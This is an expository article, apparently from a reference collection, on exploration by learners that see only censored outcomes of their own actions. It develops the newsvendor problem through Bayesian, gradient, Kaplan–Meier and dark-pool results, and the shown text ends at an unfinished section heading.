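# Safe exploration by learners that observe only the outcomes of their own actions

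## What it means to learn only from the outcomes of one's own actions

Safe exploration means learning by trial while keeping the harm done during learning within a stated limit. The learner may be a person, a firm or a computer program. It acts, observes some of the results, adjusts and acts again. This is difficult because the most informative actions are often ones that nobody yet knows to be safe.

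Learning is even harder when the learner's action also determines how much of the outcome it sees. A shopkeeper who stocks 50 newspapers and sells them all knows that at least 50 people wanted one, but can't tell whether the true number was 51 or 90, because customers who find an empty rack leave no record. Statisticians call such an observation censored, so this kind of feedback is called censored feedback. *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control* (Mukherjee, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes how small orders save money on unsold stock now but hide more of the demand, which makes later learning harder.

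### Between full information and bandit feedback

Theorists sort learning problems by what the learner sees after it acts. With full information, the learner sees the outcome of every action it could have taken. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an investor who puts all her money into one stock each day and can look up in the evening how every other stock did. At the other extreme is bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the outcome of the action it took. The paper's example is a website that shows each visitor one advertisement and learns whether the visitor clicked on it, but nothing about the other advertisements. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that medical treatment has the same form, since a doctor can give only one treatment to a given patient.

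Stocking a shop falls between these two. If a shopkeeper stocks 50 newspapers and sells 30, she knows demand exactly and can work out what any other order would have sold. If all 50 sell, she knows that an order of 40 would have sold 40, but not how many an order of 60 would have sold. *Provably More Efficient Q-Learning in the One-Sided-Feedback/Full-Feedback Settings* (2020) calls this one-sided feedback, because the shopkeeper can always work out the results of smaller orders. She can't always do the same for larger orders because customers who find the shelf empty leave. If they place back-orders instead, she sees the whole demand, so *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2026) classes that version as full feedback. In other problems, the learner can work out the results of actions above the one it chose, rather than below. *Algorithmic Chaining and the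 Role of Partial Feedback in Online Nonparametric Learning* (2017) treats a problem of this kind, with repeated auctions as its main example.

### The newsvendor model

The newsvendor problem reduces all this to a single repeated decision. Each period a seller of some perishable good chooses how much to stock before finding out the demand, and throws away whatever remains at the end. Write D for demand and y for the order. The seller observes sales, min(D, y), and usually also an indicator that records whether the stock ran out. A period in which demand reaches or exceeds stock is a stockout, and in a stockout the sales figure gives only a lower limit on demand. (The coding of the indicator varies. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor*, set it to 1 when the seller sees demand in full, so that 0 marks the stockout.)

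Each unsold unit costs the seller h, the overage cost, and each unit of unmet demand costs p, the underage cost. The cost of a period is

h(y − D)⁺ + p(D − y)⁺

where (x)⁺ stands for x if x is positive and for zero otherwise. At most one of the two terms is ever above zero.

The seller can find the best order by comparing the expected cost of one more unit with its expected saving. With probability F(y), the chance that demand is no greater than the current order y, the extra unit goes unsold and costs h. Otherwise it meets demand that would have gone unmet and saves p. Adding units therefore lowers the expected cost as long as h·F(y) is smaller than p·(1 − F(y)), and the best order is the y at which F(y) = p/(p + h). This fraction is called the critical ratio. Besbes, Chaneton and Moallemi (2017), in *The Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in the Newsvendor Problem*, also call it the service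 level, since it is the share of periods in which the best order covers all demand. The best order is thus a quantile of demand and generally differs from the average.

Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, an unsold paper costs 1 and an unmet request costs 4. The critical ratio is 4/5, so the best order is 80. On average, the shop then throws away 32 papers and turns away 2 customers per period, for a total cost of 32 + 8 = 40. Any other order y costs 0.025(y − 80)² more. An order of 50 costs 62.5 per period, of which 12.5 is for unsold papers and 50 is for unmet requests.

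A stockout also hides part of the cost. Suppose the shop stocks 50 and 70 customers come. The 20 lost sales cost it 80, but it can't compute that figure, so in this respect it knows less than a learner with bandit feedback, which sees its own payoff. The shop can still compute that stocking 30 would have cost exactly 80 more, because 20 more customers would have gone without, however many there were in all. Lugosi, Markakis and Neu (2017), in *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data*, build a learning method on this fact. Choosing between two orders requires only the difference in their costs, and the shop can estimate that difference without bias as long as it sometimes stocks at least the larger of the two. If it never stocks more than 50, it can't compare 50 with 80.

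### How a shop can order too little forever

Now suppose the shop doesn't know the demand distribution. It starts by stocking 50 and records its sales. It knows the critical-ratio rule, so it intends to order the 80th percentile of demand, and it treats its sales as demand.

In half of all periods, fewer than 50 customers come, and the shop records the true number. In the other half, it sells out and records 50. The upper half of the recorded values are therefore all 50, so the record's 80th percentile is 50. The shop orders 50 again, and the next stretch of the record looks like the last. It keeps paying 62.5 a period when it could pay 40, and it cannot learn this from more data of the same kind.

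The result depends on the shop's starting order. Had the shop started above 80, cutting off the top of the demand distribution would have left the 80th percentile unchanged, and the same faulty rule would have found the right order. If the shop starts below 80, the order can never rise, because sales never exceed the stock, but it can fall by chance. For example, if the shop looks only at its latest ten sales and orders the eighth smallest, there is about a 5.5% chance that eight or more of ten demands fall below 50, in which case the order drops and cannot recover.

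Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, study this rule under the name "sales-as-demand" and say that it mirrors common practice in retail forecasting systems that work from aggregate till reports. They calculate its worst-case performance across all bounded demand distributions. With a critical ratio of 0.8 and stock at 70% of the largest possible demand, a shop that has a handful of full observations can do worse by adding censored ones, because the censored records swamp the full ones. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) finds that stock levels spiral down when a standard forecasting model ignores stockouts, but concedes that any inventory manager would step in and correct such forecasts by judgement. Airlines have a related problem. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, analyse how wrong assumptions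 about customers can drive down both the number of seats an airline holds back for high-fare passengers and its sales of high-fare tickets.

Much the same happens wherever a decision-maker sees the results only of what it accepts. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. An employer has no record of how the applicants it rejected would have performed. A recommender system collects clicks only on the suggestions it showed. *Online Allocation and Pricing* (2019) uses the term censored feedback for this pattern, in which only accepted arrivals reveal their reward. A refusal provides less information than a stockout in a shop, which still gives a lower limit on demand, whereas a refusal gives none. A lender whose cut-off is too strict is in the same position as the shop at 50, because its loan records contain no applicants whose repayment would show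 the mistake.

### Beliefs, regret and exploration

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in, and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior after each observation. Suppose the shop thinks demand is equally likely to be uniform on 0 to 100 or uniform on 0 to 50. It stocks 40 and sells out. If it treats the sale as censored, it learns only that demand was at least 40. That has probability 0.6 under the wider range and 0.2 under the narrower one, so the probability of the wider range rises from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If the shop instead recorded demand as exactly 40, it would compare the densities 1/100 and 1/50, and the probability of the wider range would fall to a third.

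The simplest way to use a posterior is to follow a myopic policy, which takes the best action for the current period given present beliefs and ignores what the action will teach. With the beliefs just described, it orders about 73, the 80th percentile of the two distributions mixed in proportion 3 to 1. Besbes and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the myopic policy's order converges to the best one in the long run, so it does not get stuck as the shop at 50 did. A myopic learner with a critical ratio of 0.8 always picks the order at which, by its own beliefs, it will run out one time in five. If its probabilities are right on average, the actual frequency of stockouts must also settle at one in five, and only one fixed order has that frequency. The shop at 50 runs out every second period but discards the indicator that would have alerted it. It is trapped because it misreads the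 data, and being myopic would not have trapped it otherwise. The theorem assumes that the environment is drawn from the learner's prior, so a shop whose prior rules out the truth has no such guarantee. Long-run convergence also doesn't determine how much the learner loses along the way.

Regret is the extra cost that a learner incurs over T periods compared with always taking the best fixed action. The shop that stays at 50 incurs regret of 22.5 a period, or 2,250 over a hundred periods. Alon and colleagues count a player as learning only if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so by their standard the shop isn't learning. Definitions of regret differ in what they assume about demand. Lugosi and colleagues compare the learner with the order that would have been best for the demands that actually came, and assume nothing about probabilities. Chen and colleagues assume that demand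 follows a fixed distribution and compare expected costs.

Bayesian regret averages over the prior instead. In one of the two possibilities above, demand is uniform on 0 to 50. A shop that starts by ordering 50 then sees every demand in full and settles on 40, the best order, even though it mistakes sales for demand. In the other, demand runs to 100, and the shop's regret is 22.5 a period forever. At even odds, its long-run Bayesian regret is 11.25 a period, which matches neither case and is only half the regret in the bad one.

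Exploration means choosing an action partly for what it will reveal, when another action looks better for now. For the shop in our example, the exploratory action is a large order. Stocking 100 for one day costs 50 on average, 10 more than the best order, and reveals that day's demand completely. Kumar and Mouchtaki study a shop that has 50 past observations and corrects for censoring with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard statistical method. Replacing one censored observation with a fully observed one lowers the shop's worst-case regret by about 23.5%, and replacing five lowers it by about 61%. The learner needs coverage, which means it must keep taking actions large enough to reveal every part of the outcome distribution that matters. For the shop in our example, that part is demand up to at least 80.

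Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, draws one possible environment from the learner's current beliefs and takes the action that would be best in it. After the stockout at 40, it would order 80 with probability 75% and 40 with probability 25%, so its orders would vary because the learner is uncertain.

### Three things "safe" can mean

People can mean different things by safe exploration. Some want a limit on losses relative to a baseline policy, a known and acceptable way of acting. Suppose the shop has always stocked 60, and the owner will let it fall behind that policy by at most 5 a period on average. Stocking 100 instead of 60 costs at most 40 extra, when the additional 40 papers all go unsold. The shop can therefore order 100 once in every eight periods without knowing the demand distribution, because the limit holds whatever demand turns out to be.

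Other researchers want the learner never to breach a constraint while it learns. If the shop must never throw away more than 60 newspapers in a day, and demand could be zero, then only orders up to 60 are certain to comply. The shop will therefore never observe demand above 60. If it sells out on 40% of days when it orders 60, it can infer that the best order is higher, but not how much higher. A limit on customers turned away would instead push the shop towards large orders, which reveal more about demand. Whether safety and learning conflict therefore depends on which harm the constraint limits. In lending they conflict, because the lender gets data on doubtful applicants only by taking the risk of approving them.

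The third demand is that no action cause irreversible harm. The newsvendor model can't represent such harm, because leftovers vanish overnight and every period starts afresh. But a few overstocked days may close a shop with little cash, and a low average cost over a hundred periods doesn't help a business that fails in the fifth. Likewise, better results in later patients can't make up for a death in a medical trial.

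Satisfying one of these demands doesn't guarantee the others. A baseline rule may permit a single terrible day if earlier savings cover it. Formal constraints often allow a small probability of failure, and such probabilities add up. If a learner has an independent 1% chance of breaching its limit in each period, it has about a 63% chance of breaching it at least once in a hundred periods, which may be acceptable when a breach means only wasted newspapers.

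## Bayesian theory of ordering more in order to learn

A shop that follows the myopic policy chooses each order without considering later days. But today's order affects later days, because it determines how much of today's demand the shop will see. Bayesian inventory theory derives what the shop should order when it accounts for this effect, and how much it loses by ignoring it.

### The belief as the state

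The standard tool is dynamic programming, which solves a many-period problem by working backwards from the last period. It requires a state, a description of the present that contains everything relevant to the future. If leftovers perish overnight, no stock carries over to the next day, so the state is the shop's belief about demand. Besbes and colleagues trace this approach to Scarf's 1959 work, in which the shop saw all of its demand and its orders had no effect on what it learned. Ding, Puterman and Bisi (2002) show in *The Censored Newsvendor and the Optimal Acquisition of Information* that if a shop can count the customers it turns away, it faces a series of separate one-period problems, and the myopic policy solves each of them.

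Censoring links the periods. Write b for the shop's current belief, L(b, y) for today's expected cost if it orders y, and m(x) for the probability density that it assigns to a demand of x. The lowest expected cost over the n periods that remain, Vₙ(b), then satisfies

Vₙ(b) = min over y of { L(b, y) + ∫₀^y Vₙ₋₁(b | D = x) m(x) dx + P(D ≥ y) · Vₙ₋₁(b | D ≥ y) }

The integral is the future cost when demand stays below the order and the shop sees it exactly. The last term covers stockouts, after which the shop knows only that demand was at least y. The order y therefore affects both today's cost and the shop's belief at the start of tomorrow.

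This equation is hard to solve because, for most demand distributions, the belief has no compact description after a stockout. Lariviere and Porteus (1999), in *Stalking Information*, avoid this problem by using a family of distributions for which two numbers always describe the belief. One reflects the predicted size of the market, and the other counts how often the shop has observed all of the demand.

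A two-day example can be solved by hand, with costs still at 1 for an unsold paper and 4 for an unmet request. Suppose the shop believes demand is uniform, with an 80% probability that the range is 0 to 50 and a 20% probability that it is 0 to 100. The myopic order is about 44, which gives a 20% chance of selling out. If the shop sells out, it still won't know which range is right, but its probability for the wider range rises to 56%, and it orders 64 on the second day.

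If the shop orders 50 on the first day instead, a stockout proves the wider range is correct, because demand in the narrower range never exceeds 50. The extra papers increase the first day's expected cost by about 1.4 and reduce the second day's by about 2.0. The best first order is just under 50. On the second day, the shop should go back to the myopic order, because there is no third day to use what it learns.

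### Why a larger order teaches more

A shop that stocks 50 can always work out what it would have seen with a stock of 44. It could ignore the extra information and act exactly as it would have after the smaller order, so its expected future cost can't be higher than if it had stocked 44.

An order below the myopic one can't lower future costs, and it costs at least as much today because the myopic order is by definition the cheapest for today. The optimal order is therefore at least as large as the myopic one. The two can be equal, as they are at even odds between the two ranges. The myopic order is then 60, and a larger order gains nothing because any order of 50 or more separates the ranges equally well.

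Economists reached a similar result before inventory theorists did. Harpaz, Lee and Winkler (1982), in *Learning, Experimentation, and the Optimal Output Decisions of a Competitive Firm*, find that a firm that experiments with its output to learn about demand tends to overproduce, by an amount that depends on the model's parameters and on how far ahead the firm plans. Lariviere and Porteus brought the idea to retail, and the literature took the name "information stalking" from their paper. In one of their examples, the retailer may hope that demand falls short of its stock, because a stockout suggests a bigger market but gives a less precise observation of demand.

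Ding and colleagues then try to prove the result for general families of distributions. They assume that a higher value of the unknown parameter makes large demands relatively more likely, and they work backwards from the last period, checking at each step that a slightly larger order would lower future costs. The induction in their published appendix has a gap. To shorten the notation, they write the future cost as a function of the latest observation alone, and they use the same symbol after a fully observed demand and after a stockout, although the shop's beliefs differ in the two cases.

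Lu, Song and Zhu (2005) published a comment, *On "The Censored Newsvendor and the Optimal Acquisition of Information"*, and Ding and colleagues replied in the same issue. In 2008, Lu, Song and Zhu published *Analysis of perishable-inventory systems with censored demand data*, which derives an explicit condition for the optimal order. The condition shows that the optimal order is at least as large as the myopic order, and it gives the expected value of the information gained by stocking one more unit.

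Bensoussan, Çakanyıldırım and Sethi (2009), in *A Note on "The Censored Newsvendor and the Optimal Acquisition of Information"*, credit the 2008 paper with the first correct proof and offer a simpler one. They leave out the division in Bayes' rule. After a stockout at 44, the shop in the example would multiply its prior probabilities by the chances of a stockout, but would not rescale the products to add up to one. The rescaling would divide by the probability of a stockout, and the equation for Vₙ multiplies by that same probability, so skipping both steps doesn't change the result. The simpler equation also lets them prove that an optimal policy exists when the shop never closes. The 2002 conclusion therefore still holds, and the argument from discarded information supports it without assuming a particular family of distributions.

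*Dynamic Learning, Pricing, and Ordering by a Censored Newsvendor* (Bisi and Dada, 2005) studies a shop that sets its price as well as its order quantity. If the random part of demand is added to the part that depends on price, rather than multiplied by it, censoring makes it optimal to order more and charge more. The higher price reduces demand, so the shop is less likely to run out and more likely to see demand in full.

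### When unsold goods keep

The proof assumes that unsold stock does not carry over to the next day. Suppose instead that the shop sells umbrellas, which keep overnight and cost 1 per unit per day to store. There are two days, and the two ranges are equally likely. The shop decides how far to fill its shelves, and the myopic level is again 60.

If only five customers come on the first day, the shop has 55 umbrellas left. But low demand has made the narrower range more likely, so the shop now wants only 48, and it can't return the surplus. The shop has a surplus whenever fewer than 12 customers come, which has a probability of 18%, and the myopic policy doesn't account for this. With a slightly lower level, the shop reduces the risk and learns just as much, because any level of 50 or more separates the two ranges. The best level on the first day is therefore about 59, below the myopic one.

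Chen and Plambeck (2008), in *Dynamic Inventory Management with Learning About the Demand Distribution and Substitution Probability*, prove that when unsold goods keep, the optimal stock level is often below the myopic level. The desire to learn still pushes stock up, but the risk of being left with too much can push it down by more. Even so, a shop that can't see its lost sales always has a higher optimal level than an otherwise identical shop that can. For perishable goods, these two comparisons coincide.

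*Inventory Management with Partially Observed Nonstationary Demand* (2012) makes the second comparison in a harder setting, where unsold goods can be kept for later sale and demand switches between states that the manager can't observe directly. In its worked example, a manager with censored data generally carries more stock than one who sees all demand.

Substitution is another reason to stock less. When a product runs out, some customers buy something else, and the shop must run out to learn how many. Chen and Plambeck find that learning about substitution lowers the optimal stock level when the shop can observe lost sales. *Manage Inventories with Learning on Demands and Buy-up Substitution Probability* (Luo, Guo and Wang, 2023) studies an airline that sells discounted seats first and full-fare seats later. Some customers who miss the discount pay the full fare, and the airline learns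 something about demand for discounted seats from their purchases. Under certain conditions, the airline should then offer fewer discounted seats than the myopic policy would, even if it already knows how often customers trade up. If it must learn that rate too, the best number of discounted seats can be higher or lower than the myopic one, depending on fares and the airline's initial beliefs.

The rule to order more therefore depends on what the seller can learn from a stockout. When newspapers sell out, the seller can't observe the full demand and learns nothing else. A stockout of airline seats also provides some information.

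### How large the extra order should be

For perishable goods, the direction of the adjustment is settled, but the theorem doesn't give its size. Chuang and Kim (2023), in *Bayesian Inventory Control*, write the optimal order as the myopic order plus a nonnegative "exploration boost". They prove that the boost is proportional to the posterior index of dispersion of mean demand, which is

Var(mean demand | data) / E(mean demand | data)

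The variance here measures how unsure the shop is about average demand, not how much demand varies from day to day. If the shop knows the average well, the index can be close to zero even when daily demand varies a lot.

In the two-range example, mean demand is either 50 or 25, and the index is 3.3 when the higher value has a 20% probability. The index falls to 2.2 after a day when the shop sees demand below 50. It rises to 4.0 after a stockout at 44, because the shop is then less sure which range is right. A stockout at 50 would bring it to zero, because the shop would then know which range is right. A boost that follows the index is therefore largest when the shop has the most to learn and fades as data accumulate, without a fixed schedule of experiments.

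Chuang and Kim find that the boost matters when the horizon is moderate and the shop is very unsure of the parameters. In such cases, the gap between the myopic and the optimal policy can be arbitrarily large, and it grows in proportion to the index. They contrast this with research that finds the myopic policy adequate.

Besbes and colleagues, who did much of that research, study one tractable family, in which demand follows a Weibull distribution and the prior is a gamma distribution. They conclude that ordering more in order to learn is worthwhile only if three conditions hold together: the shop is very unsure of the parameter, demand varies little once the parameter is known, and the shop would often run out under the myopic policy. The second condition matters because the shop can then learn nearly everything about the parameter from a single full observation, so a large first order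 immediately repays its extra cost. If demand is noisy, the shop learns little from one more observation.

They also show that the myopic policy's relative loss disappears when the critical ratio is close to one or zero. Close to one, the shop orders so much that it sees almost all demand. Close to zero, unsold stock is so expensive compared with lost sales that exploring isn't worth the cost. The loss is also zero when there is only one period, since there is no time to use new information. As the number of periods T grows, the loss from censoring under the myopic policy, relative to the cost with full observation, shrinks at least as fast as (log T)/T. The proof compares the myopic shop with one that sees all its demand. That shop has no reason to explore, so its cost is easy to calculate, and this cost is a lower bound for any policy with censored data.

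The two groups agree that the horizon matters and that a very unsure shop has the most to gain from exploring. They disagree about whether uncertainty alone is enough to make exploring worthwhile. This may be partly because "arbitrarily large" describes the limit as uncertainty grows without bound, whereas Besbes and colleagues computed the loss over a finite range of parameters. The case for deliberately ordering more looks weak for a shop with some sales history and noisy demand. It is stronger for a new product whose average sales could be anywhere between ten and a thousand a day.

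### Why the myopic policy still finds the right order

Besbes and colleagues prove that the myopic order converges to the best order with probability one, and their theorem covers far more than the Weibull family. The proof has two parts.

The first shows why a myopic shop's stockouts must settle at the frequency the shop expects, one day in five at a critical ratio of 0.8. Each day scores +0.2 if the stock suffices and −0.8 if it runs out. Under the shop's own beliefs, each day's expected score is zero, whatever happened before. The running total is therefore a martingale, and a version of the law of large numbers implies that the average score tends to zero.

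Running out on the right fraction of days doesn't guarantee that the shop is ordering the right amount. If demand is uniform on 0 to 100, a shop that alternates between ordering 60 and 100 also runs out on one day in five, and neither order is the best one. The second part of the proof rules this out by showing that the orders converge. The shop's forecast for tomorrow, averaged over everything it might observe today, equals its current forecast. The forecast is therefore a martingale too, and it must converge because probabilities can't exceed one. Besbes and colleagues use a convergence theorem that applies to entire probability distributions. The shop orders the 80th percentile of its forecast, so its orders also converge. Their limit must be the true 80th percentile of demand, because that is the only fixed order that runs out on one day in five.

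This argument doesn't require the shop to learn the entire distribution. Its forecast may settle on the wrong distribution of demand above 80, and the shop will still order 80. Many other proofs of this kind first show that the learner identifies the true parameters, which is more than the shop needs.

The theorem assumes that each day's demand is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, which is continuous, has no gaps, and varies with the unknown parameters in a mildly regular way. The theorem also holds for goods that keep from one day to the next. Leftovers may then force the shop to hold more than it wants, but a larger stock only adds information. The shop can still tell whether demand reached the level it had aimed for, which is all the proof requires. The reasons to stock less that Chen and Plambeck identify therefore affect the shop's costs along the way, but the myopic shop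 still ends up at the right stock level.

This case is unusually favourable for safe exploration. The shop learns the right order without ever choosing one it currently believes is worse than another, because it can tell from the results of any order whether that order is too low. If it is, the stock runs out too often. A lender that refuses an applicant doesn't find out whether the refusal was a mistake.

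The same is true of some inventory problems. Luo and colleagues show that an airline that repeats the myopic decision can get stuck at a wrong allocation of seats and lose a lot of profit. The best allocation depends on how often customers who can't get a cheap seat will pay the full fare. An airline that always offers plenty of cheap seats seldom sells out of them, so it seldom observes what those customers do.

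### The same rule with misread sales

The shop that gets stuck at 50 is also myopic, but it misreads its stockouts. When it sells out of y units, it records a demand of exactly y, although demand was at least y. Ding and colleagues prove, for another purpose, that under their assumption about the parameter, learning that demand was at least y always shifts the forecast upwards compared with learning that it was exactly y. The shop's forecast is therefore too low after every stockout.

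In the two-day example, the shop that knows its data are censored orders 64 after a stockout at 44. The naive shop lowers its probability for the wider range to 11% and orders 42.

Over time, the gap becomes permanent. Every figure the naive shop records is below 50 and halves its odds on the wider range, so its order sinks towards 40. If demand runs to 100, the shop runs out on six days in ten and pays 80 a day on average, twice the cost of the best order. The informed shop sees the same sales at 40, but it takes into account that a stockout is three times as likely under the wider range, so each stockout triples its odds on that range. Ten days with six stockouts multiply those odds by about 46. If demand stops at 50, ten typical days at 40 include only two stockouts and shrink the odds by a factor of about 28.

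A deliberately large order would also correct the error of the naive shop, which treats every sales figure as demand, because one day with sales above 50 rules out the narrower range. The exploration boost is thus worth most to a learner that misreads its data, but such a learner can't calculate it because it doesn't know that some demand is hidden.

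## Guarantees for learners that start without a prior

A Bayesian shop has no guarantee if its prior rules out the truth. Nonparametric methods avoid this risk by starting without a prior. Most assume only that each day's demand is an independent draw from one unknown distribution. Theorists usually judge these methods by their worst-case regret over a broad class of distributions. The minimax regret is the lowest worst-case regret that any method can achieve.

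### Following the slope of the cost

Huh and Rusmevichientong (2009), in *A Nonparametric Asymptotic Analysis of Inventory Planning with Censored Demand*, give a method for a shop that never sees its lost sales. It relies on the slope of the expected cost, which is the change in cost per extra unit of stock. At an order of y, the slope is

h·F(y) − p·(1 − F(y))

The shop doesn't know F, but it can estimate the slope from a single day's sales. It records h if some stock is left over and −p if it sells out, and the average of these numbers equals the slope. To reduce its cost, it moves its order in the opposite direction:

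yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + εₜ·p after a stockout

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − εₜ·h after a day with leftovers

Here εₜ is a step size that the shop chooses. The method is a form of stochastic gradient descent, which finds the minimum of a function from noisy measurements of its slope.

With h = 1 and p = 4, each increase is four times as large as each decrease. The two balance only when decreases are four times as frequent, so the order settles where stock covers demand on 80% of days. At an order of 50, with demand uniform on 0 to 100, half the days end in a stockout, so the order rises by an average of 1.5 step sizes a day. A shop that mistakes sales for demand would stay stuck at 50 with the same sales records.

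Large steps move the order quickly towards 80 but then keep moving it away. Suppose the shop plans for 100 days and fixes the step size at 1.25, so it adds 5 papers after a stockout and removes 1.25 otherwise. Its expected regret is about 320, compared with 2,250 for a shop that always orders 50.

A short argument limits the regret for any distribution of demand between 0 and 100. Consider the squared distance between the shop's order and the best one. Because the cost curve is bowl-shaped, each step reduces this quantity on average by at least 2ε times the day's regret, apart from an error of at most ε²p² due to noise. A shop that starts at 50 is at most 50 away from the best order, and a squared distance can't fall below zero. The total expected regret over T days is therefore at most

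50²/(2ε) + εp²T/2

For 100 days and a step size of 1.25, the limit is 2,000, far above the 320 that the shop would incur under uniform demand. If the shop sets its step size in proportion to 1/√T, the limit grows only as √T. Over 10,000 days, the limit is 20,000, or an average of 2 a day.

Huh and Rusmevichientong show that their method's average cost exceeds the minimum by at most an amount of order 1/√T, whether or not leftovers perish. According to Lugosi and colleagues, no method can improve on regret of order √T without further assumptions. But if demand has a continuous density that stays above some positive constant, the regret grows only as log T. This condition ensures that the slope of the cost changes noticeably near the best order, so the shop can find it more quickly.

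*On Implications of Demand Censoring in the Newsvendor Problem* (Besbes and Muharremoglu, 2013) proves that under such a condition, regret must grow at least as fast as log T even for a shop that sees all its demand. Censoring may multiply the regret by a constant, but it doesn't change how fast the regret grows. A shop with censored demand also doesn't need to order extra to learn, since every order gives it some information about whether to raise or lower the next one.

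Delayed deliveries make mistakes last longer. Agrawal and Jia (2019), in *Learning in structured MDPs with convex cost functions*, study a shop whose orders take L days to arrive and whose unsold goods can be sold later. They compare it with the best policy that always tops up stock and outstanding orders to one fixed level. Their method has regret of order L√T, up to logarithmic factors, plus a term that depends on how long customers take to buy one unit. Earlier regret bounds grew exponentially with L. The extra term arises because a shop that overshoots must wait for customers to clear the surplus before it can try a lower level. Agrawal and Jia conjecture that a learner may be unable to avoid this added regret.

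### Correcting the record for stockouts

The gradient method finds the best order without estimating the distribution of demand. A shop that also needs the distribution, for example because its costs are about to change, can estimate it from censored records with the Kaplan–Meier estimator.

Suppose a shop sells 10, 20, 30, 30 and 40 units on five days. It runs out and turns customers away on the day it sells 20 and on one of the days it sells 30, so demand on those two days exceeded 20 and 30 respectively.

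The estimator takes each demand that the shop saw in full, from lowest to highest. For each value, it takes the days on which demand is known to have been at least that high and calculates the share on which demand was higher. At 10, all five days count, and demand was higher on four of them. At 30, only three days count, because it is unknown whether demand reached 30 on the day with 20 sales, and demand was higher on two of the three. The estimated chance that demand exceeds 30 is the product of these shares, 4/5 × 2/3, or 0.533, so the estimated chance that it is at most 30 is 0.467.

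If the shop treated sales as demand, it would estimate a 0.8 chance that demand is 30 or less, since four of its five figures are in that range. With a critical ratio of 0.8, it would order 30, while the corrected estimate leads to an order of 40. Discarding the two stockouts would leave two of three figures at 30 or less, giving an estimate of 0.667, which is still too high because stockouts are more common on days of high demand.

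The correction also depends on what the shop knows about a stockout. If it knows only that demand reached or exceeded its stock, it can't tell whether demand was exactly 30 or higher on the day it sold out of 30. The estimate at 30 then leaves that day out and uses only two days, and the estimated chance that demand is at most 30 rises to 0.6. *Censored Exploration and the Dark Pool Problem* (Ganchev, Kearns and colleagues, 2012) uses a formula that treats stockouts this way.

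*Adaptive Data-Driven Inventory Control with Censored Demand Based on Kaplan-Meier Estimator* (Huh, Levi and colleagues, 2011) bases an ordering policy on the Kaplan-Meier estimator. The shop repeatedly updates its estimate of the demand distribution and orders the quantile given by the critical ratio. The paper proves that for discrete demand the orders converge with probability one to the set of best orders, but it doesn't show how quickly.

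Correcting the data before choosing the policy can fail in other inventory problems. Ban (2015), in *Confidence Intervals for Data-Driven Inventory Policies with Demand Censoring*, studies a shop that refills its stock to a level S whenever it falls to a level s. If the shop corrects its demand records for censoring before calculating s and S, its estimates are inconsistent, meaning they need not approach the right levels as data accumulate.

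Ganchev and colleagues apply the estimator to dark pools, which are stock exchanges that publish little about the orders waiting on them. A trader must divide up to V shares among several pools. If a pool executes every share the trader sends, the trader learns only that the pool could have taken at least that many. Sending more shares to one pool leaves fewer for the others, so exploration has a downside even though no inventory spoils.

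The method assigns shares one at a time, each to the pool with the highest estimated chance of executing one more share. This maximises the expected number of executed shares if the estimates are right, because a pool's chance of executing one more share never rises as its allocation grows. But if a few unlucky days lead the trader to underestimate a pool, the trader may never send enough shares there to correct the mistake.

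To prevent this, the method finds, for each pool, the largest allocation for which it has enough data. It then treats the next share as if it were just as likely to be executed as the last share in that allocation. This makes pools with little data look attractive, so the method sends them more shares. Ganchev and colleagues prove that the number of rounds the trader needs to come close to the best split grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

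The number of observations required can still be very large. Suppose the trader splits ten shares, sets the permitted error ε to 0.5, and accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. The method then needs about 307,000 observations of a pool before it treats its estimate for even the first share as reliable. This number is sufficient for the proof, but the trader may learn much faster in practice.

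### When demand comes in whole units

The gradient method also assumes that demand and orders can take any value. This matters little for a shop that sells hundreds of newspapers, but the method can fail when a single unit is a large part of demand.

Suppose a baker decides each morning whether to make one cake. An unsold cake costs 1 and a missed sale costs 4, so the critical ratio is again 0.8. He should make none if nobody wants a cake on 90% of days, but one if nobody wants a cake on only 70% of days. If he always makes none, he sells none in either case, so he never finds out which case he is in.

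He has to bake some cakes to learn. In the 90% case, each test loses him 0.5 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) compared with baking none. Each further test shrinks the chance of a wrong conclusion by roughly a constant factor, but a wrong conclusion could lose him 0.5 a day for the rest of the T days. The number of tests he needs therefore grows with log T.

The same difficulty arises at any order size. The best order is the smallest whole number x for which F(x) is at least the critical ratio. A shop that orders 15 can learn how often demand is below 15, but it can't distinguish a demand of exactly 15 from a larger one. It therefore can't estimate F(15) or tell whether 15 is too low.

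Besbes and Muharremoglu prove that the worst-case regret of any method that uses only sales grows at least as fast as log T. A shop that sees all its demand can keep its total regret below a fixed limit however long it trades. Its probability of picking the wrong whole number falls exponentially with the number of observations, so the expected losses from its mistakes add up to a finite sum.

They also give a method that achieves regret of order log T for a shop that sees only sales. The shop alternates long phases, in which it orders its current best estimate, with much shorter phases, in which it orders more. Each short phase lasts roughly the logarithm of the length of the long phase before it. So when demand comes in whole units, the Bayesian conclusion that a shop should order more to learn also holds without a prior. The shop should do so on a share of days of order (log T)/T, which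 shrinks as the horizon grows.

The baker can more cheaply make no cakes and record whether anybody asks for one. This record is a lost-sales indicator. It shows whether demand exceeded stock, whereas selling out shows only that demand was at least equal to stock. Besbes and Muharremoglu prove that the indicator brings regret back below a fixed limit, even though the baker still doesn't know how many customers were turned away.

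They suggest several ways to collect this information. A shop can put up signs that prompt customers to ask staff about missing items, and an online seller can count clicks on a product after it sells out. As far as they know, all earlier nonparametric studies of discrete demand had assumed that the shop has a lost-sales indicator. This assumption removes almost all need for deliberate exploration, even though it seems minor.

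These results require F to differ from the critical ratio by a fixed margin, both at the best order and one unit below it. Suppose instead that the baker's two cases are almost identical, with the chance of no request just above 80% in one and just below it in the other. If the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, he can't reliably tell the cases apart in T days, even if he sees every request. His worst-case regret then grows as √T with or without censoring.

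### Demand that follows no fixed distribution

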